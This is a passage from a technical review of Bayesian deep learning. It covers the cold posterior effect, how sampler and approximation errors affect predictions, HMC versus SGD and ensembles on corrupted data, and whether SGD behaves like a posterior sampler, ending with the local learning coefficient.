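A faulty sampler can produce the effect even if the exact posterior predicts best at T = 1. Take the Gaussian example used earlier for SGLD, with 1,000 data points, batches of 10 and a posterior precision of a = 1,000. At temperature T, the injected noise in each step has variance εT instead of ε, and the chain settles at the variance

v = (T + εs²/4) / (a(1 − εa/4))

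where ε is the step size and s² = 100,000 is the variance of the batch gradient. With ε = 0.00001 and T = 1, the variance is 1.25 times that of the true posterior. Setting T to 0.75 makes it exactly right. Someone who tuned the temperature could report a cold posterior effect while in fact having recovered the ordinary posterior. With ε = 0.0001, the batch noise is so strong that the variance is 2.6 times too large even at T = 0.

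Izmailov and colleagues expect such excess spread from SGLD and its relatives. It may have contributed to the original result on film reviews, given how that result changed with batch size. It is a less likely explanation for CIFAR-10, where the same sampler showed no benefit from sharpening without augmentation. Removing augmentation also makes the sampler more accurate, because random crops add noise to the gradients. But the benefit remained when Nabarro and colleagues reduced that noise by averaging over eight copies of each image.

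### How the effect depends on the approximation

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximations to the posterior on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. They used four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The results depended heavily on the approximation and little on the prior.

| Type of approximation | Methods | Effect of cooling |
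|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian for each weight (mean-field) | Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Pronounced improvement |
| Gaussian around one trained network | Linearised Laplace | Large but varied with the measure |
| Networks that repel each other in weight space | SVGD, WGD | Little change |
| Networks that repel each other in function space | F-SVGD, F-WGD | Slight improvement |

If all seven methods had approximated the same posterior well, their predictions would have responded to temperature in the same way. They didn't, so at least some methods approximated it poorly. The pronounced effect in the mean-field methods shows that the effect can occur without augmentation when the approximation is crude.

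One reason may be that mean-field methods ignore correlations between weights. Odgers and colleagues showed in *Gaussian mean field variational inference can overestimate predictive variance* (2026) that these methods can underestimate the variance of the weights while overestimating the variance of the predictions, and that cooling partly corrects the predictions. For example, if two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9, and the prediction is their sum, the true variance of the prediction is 0.2. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19 and treats them as independent, so the prediction has a variance of 0.38. Cooling to T = 0.53 corrects the variance of the prediction but reduces the variance of each weight to 0.1, even further below the true value of 1.

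Neither 2026 study tested SGLD or HMC, so their results don't transfer directly to sampling. The mean-field error comes from assuming that weights are independent, which samplers don't do. The weak influence of the prior may not carry over either. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's settings fixed, and note that earlier experiments with batch-based samplers found larger differences between priors.

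A sampler can also be inaccurate without showing any cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues ran a sampler of the type used in the original experiments, with cyclical steps and a preconditioner, on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 without augmentation. Cooling doesn't help in that setting. The sampler chose the same class as HMC for only 91.0% of the test images, while one HMC chain agreed with the other two on 94.0%. The sampler's accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 89.6% for HMC.

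Comparing predictions at different temperatures is a reliable test of the sampler when researchers generate the data from the model's own prior and likelihood. T = 1 then predicts best on average, so if colder chains predict better across many such data sets, the sampler must be inaccurate. Wenzel and colleagues' sampler passed this test, but only with full-data gradients, 100 training points and networks of at most three layers with ten units each.

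## Do Bayesian averages generalise worse than SGD?

Bayesian averages usually predict better than a single SGD network when the test data resemble the training data. On ordinary test images, the most accurate sampler run at scale so far also beat a deep ensemble. The same sampler did badly on corrupted images, while cruder samplers did well. Whether Bayesian averages predict worse than SGD depends on the baseline, the training set-up, the temperature, the evaluation metric and the test data.

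### How the comparison changes the answer

On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues found that a Bayesian average sampled at T = 1 reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a single SGD network. The average beat SGD when they sampled at a lower temperature. Without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues got 89.6% with HMC at T = 1 and 83.4% with SGD.

HMC reached 89.6% accuracy, against 83.4% for its own SGD baseline. This is the relevant comparison for a researcher asking what averaging over the posterior adds when the model and data stay the same. HMC was still less accurate than the earlier SGD network, which had augmentation, batch normalisation and 50,000 training images instead of 40,960, so someone who just wants an accurate classifier would choose SGD with augmentation.

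The comparison depends on the baseline as much as on data augmentation. In the same study, an ensemble of 50 SGD networks reached 88.5% accuracy, which recovers five of the six points by which HMC beat a single SGD network. Most of HMC's advantage could therefore come from averaging many different networks, whether or not they are distributed according to the posterior.

Whether Bayesian averages or SGD performs better can also depend on the metric. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while the log-likelihood depends on the probability given to the correct label and heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on 90% of the images and 0.001 on the rest has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A second network that makes the same mistakes but gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead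 has a loss of 0.33. Averaging tends to soften predictions in this way, so it can greatly improve the log-likelihood of an overconfident network without correcting any of its classifications.

### HMC on ordinary test data

HMC had the highest accuracy and log-likelihood on all three of Izmailov and colleagues' large data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews). The baselines included SGD, SGLD, a deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference. This table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted copies of its test images.

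| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size and preconditioner | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC also did well on five small regression problems, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. It matched or beat the other methods except on the Boston housing data, where two other approximations had slightly smaller errors but much worse log-likelihoods.

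The results for calibration were less favourable to HMC. The study measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. SGD always had the largest error, and the other methods had comparable errors. On CIFAR-10, SGD was very overconfident, while the others were somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated there, even though mean-field variational inference approximated HMC's predictions poorly.

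Another common test is whether a network is less confident on unfamiliar images. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, HMC scored 0.857 on images from CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers. The deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detection method scored 0.882 and 0.991, so using it made more difference than choosing between HMC and an ensemble.

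HMC's enormous amount of computation is reasonable in a study of the posterior, but it makes HMC impractical as an alternative to SGD. SGLD is more practical. One chain took 10,000 passes through the data, compared with the ensemble's 25,000, and was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images. However, it averaged 900 networks, so each prediction took 18 times as much computation as the ensemble's.

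### HMC on corrupted images

The ranking reversed on corrupted images. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network's and eight points below SGLD's. Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC did worse than SGD on most kinds of corruption, most clearly when the corruption was strong. On heavily pixelated images, HMC classified 44% correctly and SGD 69%.

This surprised the researchers because people often recommend Bayesian averaging for such cases. The posterior is supposed to contain many explanations of the training data, which should disagree on unfamiliar inputs and so make the average cautious. The researchers even suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

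Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated the failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using smaller networks that allowed more HMC experiments. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and testing, but the correct label for each input does not. A convolutional network sampled with HMC was competitive on the ordinary MNIST test set of handwritten digits. Under the fog and brightness corruptions, the version with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When the researchers tested the digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, the HMC averages were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than SGD.

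The Bayesian averages did much better when the digits were rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 improved results on some kinds of noise but worsened them on other corruptions, with little change overall.

### Weights that the training data leave free

The explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image, as many near the edge of an MNIST digit are. A hidden unit in the first layer computes

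z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and then applies a nonlinear function. If pixel k is always zero in training, its weight wₖ is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on wₖ. If the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

p(w | D) = p(all other weights | D) × p(wₖ)

The data contain no information about wₖ, so a correct sampler draws it from the prior. SGD with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, instead pulls wₖ to zero, because the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior and nothing in the data counteracts it.

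This difference doesn't affect predictions on ordinary test images, where the pixel is still black. But suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and fog raises each pixel to 0.5. Each hidden unit in a sampled network then receives an extra input of 0.5 times the sum of 100 random weights. This input has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 × 0.2 = 1, and it differs for every unit and every sampled network. In the SGD network, the 100 weights are zero, so fog on the border has no effect.

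Averaging over many sampled networks would cancel the random inputs in a linear model, but not in a ReLU network, because a ReLU unit cuts off negative values. If the unit's normal input is 0.5 and two sampled networks add +1 and −1, the ReLU outputs are 1.5 and 0, which average to 0.75. A linear unit would output 1.5 and −0.5, which average to the correct 0.5. The average prediction of a ReLU network therefore depends on pixels that the training data never used.

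Pixels that are always black are the simplest case of this problem. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its full prior spread. If noise makes the pixels unequal at test time, the random difference between the weights affects the prediction. The follow-up paper proves this for any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. For convolutional networks, the relation must hold within every small patch that the first layer processes.

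To test the theory, Izmailov and colleagues found the directions in which the MNIST images vary most and least. Along the directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights matched the prior almost exactly and the SGD weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images. Noise along the 50 least variable directions harmed the HMC average but hardly affected SGD, while noise along the 50 most variable directions harmed both about equally. The theory also fits the pattern across corruptions, since random noise breaks linear relations between pixels, while rotating or shifting an image largely preserves them.

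Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, SGD would leave these weights at their random starting values, and the ensemble would have a similar weakness.

SGLD was the most robust method in the table, which is harder to explain. A weight that doesn't affect the training loss receives no batch noise, so SGLD should also end up sampling it from the prior. With the study's step size of 0.000001 and prior variance of 1/5, the update rule given earlier would need roughly 800 passes through the data to erase the effect of such a weight's starting value, and the chain ran for 10,000. Free weights are therefore probably not the only reason for HMC's poor result on the larger network.

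When the exact posterior itself has a problem, changing the prior can fix it but better sampling can't. The follow-up paper proposes a prior whose variance in the first layer is small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the HMC averages improved on most corruptions and became competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than a single SGD network on contrast changes to CIFAR-10 images. For the convolutional network on MNIST, this prior alone helped little, and the researchers had to design a second one.

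The same weakness can appear without any corruption when the training set is very small. Some combinations of inputs may then be constant in the training data by chance but vary in the test data. The follow-up paper found that HMC averages could also perform worse than SGD here.

### Newer samplers on larger networks

Sommer and Rügamer argue in their 2026 position paper that sampling is now about as fast as training and is close to replacing optimisation-based approximations to the posterior. They want researchers to run chains in parallel, keep most of the samples, and then find ways to compress them. They support their argument with results from three papers. In the table below, loss again means cross-entropy.

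| Network and task | Parameters sampled | Baseline | Loss, baseline | Loss, sampling | Second measure, baseline to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 | Accuracy, 90% to 91% |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 | Accuracy, 77% to 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One weight-averaged network | 0.56 | 0.31 | Calibration error, 0.014 to 0.005 |
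| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | One SGD network | 4.20 | 4.40 | AUROC for unfamiliar text, 0.80 to 0.95 |

The position paper's claim that sampling consistently matches or beats strong baselines is too strong, because sampling had the higher loss on Llama 3. The last two rows also compare an average of many networks with a single network, so they don't show whether sampling beats a deep ensemble.

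The first two rows do use ensembles. They come from Sommer and colleagues' work on microcanonical Langevin ensembles, whose chains start from trained networks. On the Vision Transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, their sampler reached 77.3% accuracy against 76.9% for the ensemble. Two older samplers were less accurate than the ensemble, at 76.4% and 75.8%, but their negative log-likelihoods were still far lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.99.

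Schlager and colleagues found the same pattern. Their samplers without burn-in improved measures of uncertainty by 7% to 10% over a deep ensemble, but improved accuracy or prediction error by an average of only 1.2% to 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 90.2% to about 91.5%. The samplers' figures are the best from a range of step sizes, so they may slightly overstate the improvement.

Starting from trained networks helps the sampler, but the computation used to train them should count towards its total. If each chain starts from one member of the ensemble and then runs for about as long as training took, the sampler uses roughly twice as much computation as the ensemble. A fair comparison would give the ensemble twice as many members.

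Sommer and Rügamer do give the ensemble a larger budget in the experiment where it needed 35 networks to match one chain. But the task was small, predicting the noise made by aircraft wings using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Each prediction also takes 1,000 network evaluations with the chain, compared with 35 for the ensemble. The position paper acknowledges this problem and estimates that using a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using an ordinary one, even when the work runs in parallel.

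Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) studied the network with 73 million parameters in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. Their sampler goes through the batches in order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the batch noise. They trained the network for 30 passes through the data, averaged its weights over the last 8, and sampled around the result for another 60. The sampled average therefore used three times as much computation as the baseline.

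Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.8%, less than it varied between the four baseline runs. Loss fell by far more than it varied between those runs. Some of that fall may come from softer predictions, as in the example of the two networks that made the same mistakes. A baseline that softened the single network's probabilities after training would have shown how much.

Paulin and colleagues compared ensembles of equal size on three smaller problems, with networks of about 0.9 to 1.6 million parameters. Sampling around each member improved accuracy slightly and improved log-likelihood and calibration more. Each sampled member again used three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

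On one of these problems, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, they used augmentation to expand 5,217 training images to 47,400 and summed the loss over all of them. This counts each original label about nine times, which is roughly equivalent to cooling the likelihood to T = 0.11. So although they report using no temperature parameter, the result is not a clean test of the posterior at T = 1.

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 on science textbooks, using ten parallel SGHMC chains for the Bayesian version and one SGD run for the baseline. They then removed the last word from 100 scientific statements, measured each model's uncertainty about the missing word, and repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan. A good uncertainty measure should be higher for the Samoan text.

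With several networks, we can separate the uncertainty within each network's prediction from the disagreement between networks. Suppose there are only two possible words. If two networks each give both words a probability of 0.5, their predictions are uncertain but identical. If one gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average is also 0.5, but the uncertainty comes largely from disagreement. Duffield and colleagues measure this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

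Total uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.80 for the SGD model and 0.90 for the ten chains. Using only the disagreement between chains raised it to 0.95. A single long SGHMC chain did not improve on SGD in this way, perhaps because it stayed in one region. This suggests that the benefit came from having ten separate runs. A deep ensemble of ten SGD runs can also measure disagreement, and without that baseline we can't tell whether the Bayesian noise contributed anything. Duffield and colleagues note that with a lot of data the noise becomes very small, so their method differs little from an ordinary deep ensemble.

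Their experiment on IMDB film reviews better isolates the effect of the noise. They ran parallel SGHMC chains at several temperatures on a network with 2.7 million parameters. At T = 0, this method would be an ordinary deep ensemble. Lowering the temperature made the predictions worse, which is evidence that the noise helped on this task.

### Evidence about the exact posterior

A Bayesian average can do worse than its baseline because the sampler is poor, even when accurate sampling from the same posterior would do better. In the HMC study, for example, SGHMC with a cyclical step size and a preconditioner was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the deep ensemble, but HMC was more accurate than the ensemble with the same architecture, prior and training images. Poor sampling may explain why Wenzel and colleagues' Bayesian average did worse than SGD on CIFAR-10 at T = 1, and data augmentation had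 also changed the distribution they were sampling.

A win by chains that stay near trained networks is equally weak evidence in favour of the exact posterior, because such chains sample something else. Paulin and colleagues make the difference explicit by adding a penalty to the energy:

U*(w) = U(w) + |w − w*|² / (2ρ²)

Here w* is the trained network and ρ is about 0.14. They also confine every weight to within 6ρ of its trained value. Their prior has a variance of 1 for most weights, so a weight that the data don't constrain has a standard deviation of 1 in the exact posterior but only about 0.14 in the local version. A chain that samples the local version should be much less vulnerable to the dead-pixel problem, because it doesn't sample the exact posterior.

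On one of their smaller problems, classifying pictures of clothing, they also ran two versions of SGHMC that targeted the whole posterior, with the same starting points and number of passes. Both predicted worse than the local chains. The whole posterior may be a worse distribution to average over, or the two samplers may have had too little time to explore it. Either way, the local chains' success isn't evidence that averaging over the whole posterior works well. Schlager and colleagues call training several networks and then sampling around each one "post-Bayesian", which is a fair description.

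A more informative test keeps the target fixed and measures whether predictions improve as the sampling gets more accurate. The closest to this is the CIFAR-10 comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, which uses HMC as an imperfect reference. On ordinary images, HMC was barely more accurate than SGLD. On corrupted images, SGHMC with a cyclical step size agreed with HMC more often than SGLD did, but it was less accurate than SGLD. For this network and prior, getting closer to the posterior brought little benefit on ordinary images and reduced accuracy on corrupted ones.

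## Does the posterior describe the networks that SGD finds?

With thousands of correctly labelled examples, SGD and the posterior seem to favour the same functions. With a few dozen, the networks SGD finds are much better than typical random networks that fit the data. In a toy model small enough to analyse exactly, SGD passes through some of the solutions that the posterior favours, but researchers never saw the posterior's most distinctive switch occur during SGD.

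Posterior samples can be a poor guide to a trained network if SGD favors different solutions than the posterior does. Suppose 90% of the posterior probability is on networks that solve a task by one method and 10% is on networks that use another, but SGD nearly always finds the second kind. Even a perfect sampler would then mostly draw networks that SGD rarely finds.

### When SGD would be a sampler

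With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats this bouncing as a process with a stationary distribution, which the user can bring close to the posterior by choosing suitable settings. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be closer if SGD's gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, because SGD would then follow the Langevin equation.

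Real batch noise doesn't meet this condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction, where a Bayesian learner would not. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that SGD resembles the posterior, so researchers have to compare the two directly.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares SGD with the posterior in function space. The task was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, and two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. This still allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

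Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images a million times from random starts, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then counted how often each function appeared.

The Bayesian prior was the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute. The likelihood was 1 for a function that fits every training label and 0 for any other, so the posterior probability of a function that fits is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The researchers approximated this posterior with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers get wider. They conditioned the Gaussian process on the training data, drew a million functions from it, turned the outputs into labels and again counted how often each function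 appeared. This works for networks trained on squared error. Cross-entropy needed a further approximation, and the match was looser.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample, and their probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The correlations were similar for film reviews and pictures of clothing, and with other optimisers.

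The match is less remarkable than it seems given 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were almost independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of error rates for single images. Suppose both methods misclassify one ambiguous digit 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and make no other mistakes. Both will then produce the same four functions, with probabilities of 63%, 27%, 7% and 3%. The two methods may agree on hundreds of functions mostly because they tend to misclassify the same few digits.

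The match also depends on clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the optimiser's test error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. They suggest that random networks' strong bias towards simple functions normally outweighs the optimiser's peculiarities, and that wrong labels weaken this bias.

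Their posterior also differs from the one HMC samples at T = 1 because it excludes any function that gets a training label wrong, which makes it more like a cold posterior. The agreement with SGD therefore doesn't extend to the T = 1 posterior, whose individual samples fit the training data less well than SGD solutions do.

### Guessing weights until they fit

For very small training sets, researchers can avoid both the Gaussian process and the Markov chain by using a method called guess-and-check. They repeatedly draw all the weights at random and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. With the same all-or-nothing likelihood, each network they keep is an independent draw from the exact posterior. The method soon becomes too slow as the training set grows. If a network's labels were coin flips, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take about four billion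 guesses.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported that guess-and-check gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's, using 2 to 32 training images and LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights. They explained this with the volume hypothesis: among the networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that don't. On this view, SGD generalises well because good networks are easy to find. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the idea that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler leads to similar predictions, since networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian random weights.

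*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the architecture rather than the loss. The result held with a different loss function but disappeared with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. They acknowledge in a set of slides that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. The restriction removes part of the difference we want to measure between the two distributions.

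Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that whether SGD and guess-and-check give similar test accuracy can depend on SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

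The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts. But the scale does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops before it has moved the boundary away from the training images.

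Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but SGD improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. With so few training examples, SGD evidently tends to find networks that are rare in the posterior.

To separate the optimiser's bias from the architecture's, they varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at most 32 training images. Increasing the width improved SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, so they attributed the improvement to the optimiser. Deeper networks made guess-and-check worse and left SGD the same or worse, which they attributed to the architecture. Depth doesn't always have this effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simpler model, and proves that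 the volume hypothesis fails for large widths but holds for large depths.

The number of training examples may explain why Peleg and Hein's results differ so much from those of Mingard and colleagues. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested training sets of up to 600 images from ten classes, using networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Guessing weights would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They calculated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it in order to visit all combinations equally. The table gives test accuracies for their smallest network on MNIST.

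| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. It shrank in all 12 combinations of data set, network and training method when the data grew from 30 to 300 images, but increased in four of them from 300 to 600.

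The trend also depends on how we measure the gap. With 30 training images from MNIST, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell. The experiment compares only accuracies, and two methods with equal accuracy can find different functions. But the overall trend fits the earlier function counts, in which the correlation between SGD and the posterior tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

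### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared solutions in weight space. Their network squeezes six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one input is active at a time. Each column of W gives one input's position in a plane, so we can draw a solution as six points. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has zero gradient at several solutions shaped like regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

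The posterior's preference between these regions changes with the number of examples n. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability, and a region's free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ log n + c

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, c is roughly constant, and λ is the LLC, which is larger when fewer nearby weight settings are almost as good. The pentagon has L = 0.0687 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has L = 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. Doubling n doubles the hexagon's advantage from its lower loss but adds only about 1 to its penalty from the higher LLC, so the hexagon has more posterior probability once n is large enough.

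The formula predicts a switch near n = 600, and samples from the No-U-Turn Sampler showed it between 600 and 700. This agreement is good evidence that the sampler worked on this model, which has only 18 parameters. Below n = 400, the researchers had trouble classifying the samples, and the formula may not apply.

The SGD experiments used a fixed n of 1,000 and followed the network during training. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the known polygons and their variants, and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated LLC. SGD and the posterior therefore share many solutions, and both tend to move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

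SGD and the posterior differ in which transitions they make. Most of the SGD transitions were between variants of a square, and the longest sequence went from a square to a pentagon. The researchers never saw SGD go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a higher posterior probability at n = 1,000. They suggest that this transition may be possible but very unlikely. As data are added, the posterior can shift probability between distant regions, while SGD has to move along a path between them.

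Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition during SGD training has a matching switch in the posterior as n grows, though a switch in the posterior need not have a matching SGD transition. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. They started SGD either near a square with high loss or from posterior samples for n = 100, so the experiment doesn't show how often SGD reaches each polygon from an ordinary random start.

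### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

If the posterior and SGD share solutions but visit them at different rates, a correction for how easily SGD can reach each region might connect them. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive one by comparing late training to a particle drifting through porous rock. In open space, a randomly moving particle's typical distance from its start grows as the square root of time. In rock, dead ends and narrow passages slow it down. They model the distance that the weights travel in time t as

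R(t) ∝ t^(d/2λ)

Here λ is again the LLC, and d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the nearby low-loss region. They then derive a local diffusion rate K and a steady state:

K = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)  and  p_SGD(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/K) = p(D | w)^(1/(nK))

where L is the average log-loss over n examples and ξ is the length scale over which the model averages out small details. In this model, SGD samples the likelihood at temperature T = nK. With 1,000 examples and K = 0.001, T would be 1, and SGD would match the posterior under a flat prior.

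The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, weights near a point of zero gradient, and a diffusion rate that is the same in all directions late in training. It also assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state and that the LLC is constant within the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that a steady state may not exist and that the theory doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

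The distance formula fitted the movement of several small language models and image classifiers very well. But the researchers calculated d from the measured slope and the estimated LLC, so any power law would fit, whatever the LLC was. Their prediction that d never exceeds λ is likewise equivalent to predicting that the weights move no faster than ordinary diffusion. They also found that the average LLC correlated with the distance travelled on MNIST, which is more direct evidence that the LLC matters.

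To test the steady state, they trained many small networks on a toy data set of two interlocking half-moons and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the researchers chose ξ to make the theory fit these same SGD results, and they approximated the posterior with SGLD, which has its own errors. In addition, the theorem describes only the distribution within one region of constant LLC, so it doesn't determine how SGD divides its runs among clusters.

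The choice of ξ can reverse the correction. When ξ is above 1, a higher LLC means slower diffusion, as the paper describes. But the test used a value of 0.5, and when ξ is below 1, a higher LLC means faster diffusion.

### Which similarities have support

The function counts are evidence that SGD and the posterior favor similar functions, at least for wide networks with plenty of clean data. The toy model is evidence that they find similar local geometry, because both settle near the same polygons, but not that they do so with similar frequency. The guess-and-check experiments on tiny training sets don't support similarity in either functions or local geometry. The porous-medium theory needs a test in which ξ is fixed in advance.

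An LLC estimate describes the loss around a network that SGD has already found, so it doesn't require SGD to sample the posterior. But using the free energy formula to explain why SGD found that network does require an assumption about SGD. The formula predicts which regions the posterior favours, and the explanation assumes that SGD favours them too.

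## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the region around a trained network's weights where the loss is within a small tolerance of the network's own loss. It measures how quickly the region's volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. Researchers estimate it by running SGLD near the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A theorem guarantees that an average of this kind converges to the right value, but it doesn't cover the version researchers run on neural networks.

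### Measuring the volume of good weights

Let w₀ be a local minimum of the loss L, where L is the average over all possible data and not just the training set. Collect the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of L(w₀), and call their volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the formula has no logarithm. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this definition by taking an older one for a whole model and restricting it to the neighbourhood of one minimum.

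If the loss is w², it is below ε when |w| < √ε. These weights fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss with two weights, (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the weights with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), and its length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood. So λ is 1/2, the same as for a quadratic loss with one weight.

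The LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum, because halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). It is half a bit for a loss of w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

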